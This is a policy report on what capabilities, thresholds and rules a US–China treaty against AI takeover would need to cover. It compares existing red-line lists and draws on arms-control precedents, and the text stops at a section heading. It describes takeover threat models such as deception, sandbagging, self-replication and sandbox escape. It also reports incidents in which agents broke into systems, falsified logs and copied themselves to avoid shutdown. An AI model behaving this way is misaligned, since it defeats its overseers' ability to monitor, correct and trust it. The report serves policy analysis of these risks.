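# What a US–China agreement to reduce AI takeover risk would have to regulate: dangerous capabilities, architectures and research

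## Background: the risk, the proposals and what the two governments have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China on AI takeover risk would limit how far, and by what methods, developers may advance AI. Its purpose would be to keep AI systems from gaining lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. No such agreement exists. Since 2024 the two governments have talked about the dangers of AI and promised to warn each other of serious incidents, while outside groups have drafted rules that go much further.

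### How developers train, test and release a model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training rather than writing the model's abilities line by line. In the first stage, pretraining, the parameters start out random. A program feeds the model text, code and images, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge, but the model does not yet follow instructions reliably. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and have it attempt tasks, rewarding successful attempts (reinforcement learning). Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses is called the training compute.

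Because developers do not write a model's abilities into it directly, they have to discover them by giving tasks to saved intermediate versions (checkpoints) and then, more thoroughly, to the finished model. Before a release, they usually also test whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and some invite outside testers to do the same.

To deploy a model, a company usually runs it on its own servers and sells access, which lets the company filter requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer may instead publish the parameters, after which anyone can download and run the model and nobody can recall it. Many customers now use models as agents, with software that gives the model tools such as a browser and a command line so that it can work through a long task with little supervision. A company can also use a new model internally well before releasing it, for instance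 to write code for its successor. A rule that applied only at public release would not cover this internal use, so an agreement has to specify at which of these stages each limit applies.

### Takeover risk

The worry arises because training reinforces behaviour that scores well, and quite different aims can produce the same scores. A model may end up pursuing the aims its developers intended, or others that happened to score just as well during training. Getting a system to pursue the intended aims is called the alignment problem, and researchers have no method that guarantees success.

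When a weak model has the wrong aims, the problem shows up as errors and its developers correct it. A much more capable system with the wrong aims could foresee the correction and would have reason to avoid it by behaving well under observation, copying itself elsewhere, or acquiring money and computing power. If such systems could defeat every attempt to retrain them or shut them down, people could no longer undo the mistake, which distinguishes a takeover from an ordinary accident, however severe. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious.

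One can accept the early steps of the argument for takeover risk and doubt the last. Training on human writing and human feedback may produce aims close enough to the intended ones. Holding power over billions of people also takes factories, energy and some defence against armies, which clever planning alone does not supply. Recent incidents bear only on the early steps. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cited a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. The incident shows that present agents sometimes exceed their instructions and hide what they have done, but it offers no evidence on whether later ones could keep control against determined human opposition.

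Opinions on the size of the risk vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, opens the *Summary* of its draft treaty by saying that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. President Trump, quoted in the same VOA report as Wang, calls the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Even a much smaller chance of an irreversible loss than MIRI estimates would justify an agreement, though with less burdensome limits.

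### Why one country's rules may not suffice

An AI takeover would affect people beyond the country whose company built the system, so a strict law in either the United States or China would still leave that country exposed to systems trained in the other. Restraint by one side would also put it at a disadvantage, because the other would keep gaining the commercial and military benefits of better AI. MIRI describes this as a coordination problem in which no state gains from building machines that escape control, but none wants to fall behind its rivals.

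How hard the problem is depends on how the governments expect a race to end. If both think it would probably end in loss of control, whoever won, each prefers joint restraint to every other outcome, including winning, and will hold back once it is confident that the other is doing so. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and good verification would mostly solve it. But if one government expects the winner to keep control of its systems and gain greatly, it may do better by racing whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, only a penalty for cheating will make it comply.

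MIRI's argument assumes that the two countries are in an assurance game, but American officials often speak as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side in AI talks with China, said in November 2026 that US laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

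A country far enough ahead could slow down alone and use part of its lead to work on safety. The United States probably isn't that far ahead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the American advantage is real but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. MIRI judges that the two countries lead the rest of the world by a substantial margin, so its draft agreement starts with them as the only signatories. Other countries would have to join later, because better algorithms and hardware steadily lower the cost of training a dangerous system.

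### Rules, checking and enforcement

An agreement needs rules on what developers may do, a way to check that both sides comply, and consequences if one does not. Articles I, II, IV and VIII of MIRI's draft contain most of the rules. They would ban superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), define the agreement's terms, and restrict training runs and research. Much of Articles V to VII, IX and X deals with checking compliance. The parties would gather AI chips into monitored facilities, track the chip supply chain, admit inspectors at short notice and protect whistleblowers. Articles XI and XII cover enforcement, which starts with a five-day deadline for answering an inquiry and can escalate to sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted military action.

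This report focuses on the rules an agreement would need, and discusses verification and enforcement only where a rule depends on them. Most of the difficulty peculiar to AI is in writing the rules. Arms control offers models for inspection, and MIRI borrows freely from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but those treaties could name the object they banned, which is harder to do for AI. Inspectors who account for every chip achieve little if the rules permit the training run that produces the dangerous model.

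Three proposals recur in what follows, and they differ first of all in what they would forbid.

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would bar work towards superintelligence, prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, and restrict research that advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. The training limit is less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the draft would forbid new training on the scale that produced the leading models of recent years.

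*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would let development continue under joint regulation. The project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid and disastrous AI progress. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown" that delays superintelligence to 2040. Under the plan, several companies in several countries would advance towards it slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

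The oldest of the three, CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards), dates from 2023. Under it, governments and companies would refrain from training runs highly likely to produce powerful misaligned systems. Regulators would identify those runs by indirect signs, such as their size or their use of reinforcement learning. CHARTS outlines a regime without the treaty language that MIRI supplies, but it states plainly that a rule can apply to training before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

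### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, carried in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the two delegations explained their views of the risks and their domestic measures. China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector and argued for the United Nations as the main forum. The account lists no new commitments. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

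Little followed until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At the time, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" intended particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

The dialogue took shape in September as part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported the Chinese commerce ministry's account of talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The ministry said the negotiating teams had placed the dialogue under Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent and had already held a first session. Xi then visited the White House, and each government issued its own version of the outcome.

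The American statement, summarised in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue is to meet next by November. The statement added that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel but referred to artificial intelligence throughout. Mint quoted the ministry as saying that China "respects the US side's wording", which stops short of adopting the new name. Two days later, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

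The dispute over the name matters because a joint text that limited "SI" without defining it could leave unclear which systems it covered. In MIRI's draft, "superintelligence" refers to something nobody has yet built, while current American usage of "super intelligence" includes ordinary chatbots.

The scope of the incident channel is also unsettled. Berkowitz noted that neither side had said which incidents would warrant its use. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested to VOA that one trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as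 an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under that threshold, an agent that escaped without doing visible damage might go unreported, even though its escape would be more informative about takeover risk than such an accident.

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that he had earlier named uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible topics. Uncontrollable agents are part of takeover risk,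 but the spread of weapons capabilities is a risk from human misuse of AI, which a government can take seriously without considering takeover.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks contains this. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. The understanding is more a shared attitude than a rule, because it leaves open a question the Czech article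 also raises, whether a commander can approve a whole operation or must confirm each strike.

Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session. Whether that session took place is unclear.

Neither government has accepted limits on AI development. The nuclear and military understandings cover how states use AI, and the incident channel covers what they tell each other, but none of them restricts what companies in either country may train. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. After Shenzhen he also said that both he and Xi want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he did not specify any. The Commerce Department tightened China's access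 to advanced chips three days before the two men met.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its draft at once, and it imagines a series of earlier steps. Both countries would begin by renouncing AI attacks on critical infrastructure and tracking chips and research at home. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, regularly disclose what their most consequential systems can do, and give advance notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training only after that. By the end of November 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed on a channel and little else in this sequence. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Gilad Abiri proposed a larger step in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("China–US AI dialogue: what should be discussed next", 2026). He wrote that the two governments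 should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

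## Which capabilities would make a takeover possible

One way to decide which capabilities an agreement should limit is to work back from what a takeover would require. An AI system would have to hide its misaligned aims, avoid correction, and gain enough power over people and equipment to make the takeover permanent. It would also have to keep carrying out its plan for months while people worked against it.

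Six skills cover most of what an AI would need for a takeover: strategic deception, cyberattacks, self-replication, persuasion, weapons development and long autonomous planning. A seventh, automated AI research, would contribute indirectly by improving all the others. Few of these skills would be enough alone, and the danger grows when one system has several. A model that could only deceive people, however well, would be a nuisance. So would a program that could only copy itself between machines, as computer worms have done for decades.

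### Escaping and surviving

Offensive cyber skill would probably contribute more to a takeover than any other single capability. A system that can find and exploit unknown software flaws could break out of a test environment, steal computing power and disable the programs that monitor it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the capability levels at which the company must add safeguards, warns that cyber skill combined with long-range autonomy could let a model bypass its sandboxes and monitoring. The company might then lose its ability to track and contain any other risk.

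This skill has advanced quickly. In February 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al.), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, still described models that solved easy and medium hacking exercises but consistently failed those that required long planning. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework. OpenAI judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

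That is a company's assessment of its own model, but actual incidents suggest the same. In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents also broke out of an internal sandbox and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Those agents ran on a different model from Astra. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less elaborate incidents.

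Self-replication would make an escape hard to reverse, because developers could no longer end it by switching off one data centre. To test whether models would copy themselves to stay in operation, Liu and colleagues ran 21 model variants as agents on a cluster, a group of machines whose management software starts and stops programs. They told each agent to keep its service available while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. The process also removed any extra copies started in the same installation, so an agent succeeded only if it created a new, separate installation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed this in 70 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 50 per cent. Fourteen of the 21 variants never did, including Mistral Small, which launched extra copies in every run.

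These figures are weaker evidence than the word "self-replication" suggests, because the agents could already start programs on the cluster and they copied a ready-made software package. OpenAI's definition of the dangerous skill also requires a system to resist shutdown and acquire the resources to maintain and expand its operations. But the tested models dated from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. An earlier version of the experiment also found that some highly capable models stayed within their limits while others of similar ability multiplied without restraint, so an agreement that limited replication skill would treat both kinds alike.

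Strategic deception matters because it can hide every other capability on the list. A model that deliberately underperforms during a test (sandbagging) can make any of them look absent. The evidence concerns models' tendencies more than their skill at deceiving. Liu and colleagues found that training data with only 1 to 5 per cent flawed examples was enough to make models dishonest in unrelated areas. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI says that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Neither finding establishes that a current model could deceive its developers for months, but both suggest that the problem could get worse without anyone intending it.

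### Gaining power over people

An AI system that still depended on people to run power stations and command armies would have to persuade, pay or coerce some of them. Large-scale persuasion is therefore a plausible part of a takeover, though AI companies disagree about whether to track it. OpenAI dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepted that society would have to respond to many forms of AI persuasion but argued that OpenAI should still monitor it.

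A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, returned to the subject. It calls its approach to "harmful manipulation" exploratory and says that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release. That is reasonable for influence campaigns run through a public product, but it would miss a model that manipulated its own developers before release.

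Liu and colleagues report that recent reasoning models are much more persuasive than earlier ones. In their newest experiments, however, the models were tested on other language models, whose opinions may shift for reasons that would not persuade a person. A training method they devised reduced those shifts by up to 62 per cent.

An AI system that could develop weapons could use them to threaten people. The Institute for Progress cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Whether this helps an AI system or only a human criminal depends on who does the laboratory work. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers either a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent or one that, connected to equipment, completes the whole production of a biological threat without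 human involvement. Only the second kind of model would not need a human accomplice. Even then, a weapon would not by itself give the system lasting control if it killed the people who maintain the chips and the power supply.

Long autonomous planning lets a model combine its other skills. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to realise a serious threat such as a cyberattack. This ability is harmless by itself and commercially valuable. The length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every seven months over the long run, and much of that growth comes from companies trying to build better office assistants. An agreement could hardly ban long planning outright, but it could treat it as an aggravating factor, so that a given level of hacking skill would trigger stricter rules for a model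 that could also work unsupervised for weeks.

### Whether automated AI research should be the first line

Every other skill on the list comes from AI research, so a system that sped up the research would leave people less time to notice and prepare for each new danger. The Institute for Progress adds that automating the research could reduce human oversight, since fewer people would follow how each model was developed. In the most worrying case it considers, advances as large as the jump in cyber capability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos would arrive every week or every day. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development.

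The companies' own figures suggest that the automation of AI research is well advanced. In one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement and two human researchers achieved 23 per cent, with roughly five to seven days for each side. The human sample was small, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates from a simple model that AI will do over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have named 2028 as the date for full automation.

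Automating tasks does not necessarily speed up progress. On Anthropic's benchmarks, its Mythos models follow a new, steeper trend, but independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that even full automation might only sustain the current pace. Data could run short, or gains in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

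A threshold based on speed would also take effect late. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for self-improvement if the model brings about a generation's worth of progress (its example is the step from o1 to o3) in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If the pace lasted three months, about three new generations would be developed before the company could be sure it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's alternative criterion, "a superhuman research-scientist agent", could be met earlier, but two governments could spend a long time disagreeing about what qualifies.

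Dangerous capabilities can also emerge before AI research is automated. Astra reached OpenAI's top cyber level in September 2026, well before the companies expect full automation, so it would not have triggered an agreement whose only tripwire was automated research. There is a strong case for giving automated research the most attention and the widest safety margin, but not for delaying the other limits. The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional rule consistent with this approach. Regulators would specify in advance which automated research activities pose severe risks, and a company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power from those activities to safety work or to practical uses of existing models.

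### What the existing lists contain

The closest thing to a shared US–Chinese list comes from scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together researchers from China and the West, and their Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It names five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

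- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines.

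The signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* later repeated that developers must demonstrate to their domestic authorities that their systems will not cross such lines. Senior Chinese officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this did not commit anyone to anything. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

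The Beijing wording would also cause problems in a treaty. Only the line on power concerns what a system does, while the other four concern what it can do or help others do. In the Shanghai experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was instructed only to keep a service running, and it created a separate copy of itself. It is unclear whether those instructions counted as "explicit human approval", so a model from early 2025 may already have crossed the first line, on replication.

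Companies have written more detailed lists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published frameworks, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* works backwards from catastrophic outcomes in three domains: cyber security, chemical and biological harm, and loss of control. In China, the first edition of the Shanghai laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defined seven risk areas. It paired each "red line", a threshold for intolerable risk, with a "yellow line" that gives early warning.

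The table compares how four of these documents treat the seven skills. "Tracked" means that OpenAI tests for the skill and ties safeguards to it, and "under study" means that OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for it.

| Capability | IDAIS, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Red line, unless humans approve and assist | Tracked | Part of loss of control | Own category |
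| Offensive cyber skill | Red line for autonomous, seriously harmful attacks | Tracked | Own category | Own category |
| Self-replication | Red line, unless humans approve and assist | Under study | Not named; top tier includes acquiring resources | Own category |
| Strategic deception | Red line if it conceals a breach of another line | Under study | Part of loss of control | Own category |
| Persuasion | Absent | Absent | Own category, exploratory | Own category |
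| Weapons development | Red line | Tracked for biology and chemistry; nuclear under study | Own category | Biology and chemistry |
| Long autonomous planning | Absent | Under study | Part of loss of control | Absent |

All four documents cover automated research, cyber offence and weapons, which is encouraging for negotiators because one is Chinese and another involved scientists from both countries. Government and corporate documents offer vaguer support. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump rescinded the American executive order that was prominent among them, and the subjects of strongest agreement included transparency towards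 users, which has little to do with takeover.

The lists are weakest on the skills most specific to takeover, partly because of how companies choose what to track. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a capability qualifies only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring measurability makes sense for a company that has to run tests before each release, but OpenAI leaves replication and deception for further study partly because they are hard to measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar bias across the industry: measures against loss of control remained "vastly underdeveloped", and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified risks.

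Of the four lists, only the Shanghai laboratory's has a separate category for collusion between AI systems, and it mainly concerns fraud and the theft of information. The agents in the July attack cooperated, and a group of models may be able to do what no member could do alone, so tests of single models can understate the danger. The four lists also include little about control of physical production, which a system would need in order to do without people. The closest entry is in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Workshop participants included autonomous control of critical infrastructure among seven domains for red lines, but they did not fully agree on the specific lines.

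Companies can also change their lists when they like. OpenAI removed persuasion, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the whole framework as its models approached or crossed the old thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) for retreating from its commitments to pause, and asked the company to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Under a treaty, neither government could drop an item without the other's consent. That is an advantage over voluntary frameworks, but it also gives each government a reason to resist including an item.

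### Whether misuse belongs in a separate list

Governments worry about some of these skills mainly because people could misuse them. Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors is an example. The argument for listing takeover capabilities separately is that misuse and takeover call for different rules. Filters that refuse a terrorist's request don't stop a model that acts on its own initiative. Outsiders can misuse a model once a company releases it or someone steals it, whereas a takeover could begin while a company is using the model internally.

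OpenAI's safeguards already follow this division to some extent. When a model reaches the High level in biology, one step below Critical, OpenAI must secure it against theft and add protections against misuse before releasing it. For cyber capability at the same level, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement at that level, it requires only the security controls.

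Some capabilities belong on both the misuse list and the takeover list. The ability to break into hardened systems, for example, would help both a criminal gang and an escaping model, so it needs different rules on each list. Biological capabilities are easier to separate. Helping a novice make a known pathogen is a misuse problem, and should be compared with what that person could do using older tools. Producing a pathogen without any human involvement belongs on the takeover list.

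So the argument for two lists holds as long as the lists separate rules, not skills. Having two lists would also help politically, because the governments could adopt the misuse list while they still disagreed about whether takeover was a serious possibility. The risk is that they would stop there, with measures such as release controls that leave internal development unregulated.

### Why general competence resists listing

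All seven skills draw on a more general ability to understand problems, plan and correct mistakes. A developer who improves a model's programming will usually also improve its hacking and its usefulness for AI research, even without trying to. A model may also combine permitted skills in a way nobody thought to list.

OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers show how hard it is to separate dangerous capabilities from commercially valuable ones. A model at the highest tier is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", can work alone for extended periods, and can avoid detection so well that monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading human control. Only the ability to avoid detection is specifically dangerous. The other two abilities would make a model extremely useful at work, and companies hope to sell them.

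In November 2026 OpenAI proposed to limit general ability directly, with "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. As the basis for thresholds it suggested perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word (or fragment of a word) that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* such units, then

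perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

A limit on perplexity would cover skills that no one has listed, since predicting text well draws on knowledge of nearly everything people write about. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with equal perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to plan an attack if only one had learned to reason at length. The limit would also restrain models used for medicine and science as much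 as those used for hacking, so the parties would give up benefits that they could keep by restricting only a list of named dangers.

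## How a capabilities schedule would be written

Once the parties have chosen which capabilities to restrict, they have to write rules that a developer can follow and an inspector can apply. For "offensive cyber skill", for example, the rules would have to specify what level of skill is too high, who measures it, and what a developer must do when a model reaches that level. Naming the capability is not enough, because current models can already find some software flaws.

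### The parts of an entry

A complete entry includes a capability, a level of capability, a test that defines that level, the stage of a model's life when the rule applies, and the duty the rule imposes.

Drafters are most likely to be vague about the test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reviewed OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a US federal law line by line. She found that its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend on the phrase "severe risk", which the blueprint never defines. She compares this with a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, nobody had settled which incidents count as "critical". Two rival governments are unlikely to do better at agreeing on what a vague word means, so an entry should specify the test's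 tasks, tools, computing budget and pass mark.

A treaty also could not rely on a test that one government keeps secret from the other. According to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, an American executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The two governments could instead publish the method and some sample tasks, and jointly keep the real test tasks secret so that developers could not train on them. Even this would be awkward for cyber skills, because a good set of hacking tasks reveals which flaws its writers know about.

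A capabilities schedule can set a different duty for the same capability at each stage, from training and internal use to sale and release of the weights. The duty may be to report, obtain a licence, add a safeguard or stop the activity.

MIRI's draft describes a licence in detail, but ties it to the amount of computation rather than to a capability. For a medium-sized training run, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the agreement's technical body could ask for checkpoints and pause the run if they looked alarming. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the draft, would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but chose computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A capability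 rule can therefore affect training only by requiring the developer to test checkpoints at agreed intervals and stop if one exceeds the capability limit.

A licensing rule must also say what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Under OpenAI's blueprint, as Khan reads it, a government body must evaluate a model before release but cannot block it, and the developer may go ahead if the evaluation is late. An overworked inspectorate would then let models through before it had finished evaluating them. A treaty on irreversible risks should treat a missed deadline as a refusal.

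### Flat and conditional bans

A flat ban forbids a level of capability until the parties amend the treaty. A conditional ban forbids it until a developer submits a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use) and the regulators accept it. Acceptance covers only that system and that use, so permission to run a model in a sealed laboratory would not extend to selling it.

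MIRI's ban on superintelligence makes no exceptions for individual developers, but Scher and colleagues intend the whole agreement to end when conditions improve. They suggest waiting until the alignment field has a years-long record of solving its problems, there is a consensus on which methods work, misuse is strongly controlled, and development takes place in a globally monitored project. A company could not meet these conditions by making a good case for its own model.

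For the most dangerous systems, a flat ban and a conditional ban would have the same effect today, because without a reliable alignment method, an honest regulator would reject every safety case. They would differ later, under commercial pressure. A government that wanted to get round a flat ban would have to persuade its rival to change the treaty, whereas under a conditional ban it would only have to persuade the examiners, some of whom would come from the applicant's own country. But a flat ban on something very valuable would give both governments a growing reason to leave the treaty.

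Conditional rules also make an agreement easier to sign. The Institute for Progress suggests that concrete thresholds could help people compromise when they disagree about how far AI will automate research. A government that expects a threshold never to be reached gives up little by accepting a rule that depends on it. These reasons favour conditional bans at most levels and a flat ban only for systems whose failure nobody could correct.

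### What the chemical weapons treaty offers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the obvious model for a schedule. Its schedules identify chemicals for declaration and inspection, while Article II defines what the treaty bans. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the treaty, reproduces the article's wording. A toxic chemical or its precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as farming or medicine, and has only kinds and amounts that suit that purpose. This general-purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals, including any not yet invented.

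The Novichok nerve agents show why a treaty needs both a general ban and a list of specific substances. When attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list these agents. The attack still counted as use of a chemical weapon under the general ban, but no state had been obliged to declare the substances. The convention's members added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019.

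The treaty sorts chemicals by danger and by ordinary usefulness:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals with a history as weapons or a high potential for such use, and with little or no peaceful use. Sarin is one. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, from the organisation that runs the inspections, also allows a chemical to be added because its structure closely resembles that of a listed one and it probably has comparable properties.
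- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into both inks and mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War and now an ingredient of plastics.

The duties are lighter for the more ordinary chemicals in Schedule 3. A site must submit an advance declaration only if it will make more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year, according to UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for British companies.

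AI capabilities could be sorted in the same way. Long autonomous planning has many commercial uses, as phosgene does, so requiring reports would suit it better than a ban. The ability to evade monitoring resembles sarin, because hardly anyone outside controlled safety research has a legitimate need for it.

The general-purpose criterion is harder to borrow because it depends on intent, and a developer whose model takes over will probably not have intended it. MIRI's draft presumes that development that breaks its training limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says. This presumption does not cover a model that stays within the limits and turns out to be dangerous. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", but that definition would not help identify such a model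 because nobody could safely test for it.

A general clause for AI would have to depend on what a developer knew or could have found out. It might ban training or running any system that reasonable testing would show can resist correction, even if the schedule does not name the skill involved. Lawyers would argue over "reasonable", but the clause would at least stop developers from defending a plainly dangerous system by arguing that the schedule did not cover it.

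### What the fentanyl rule offers

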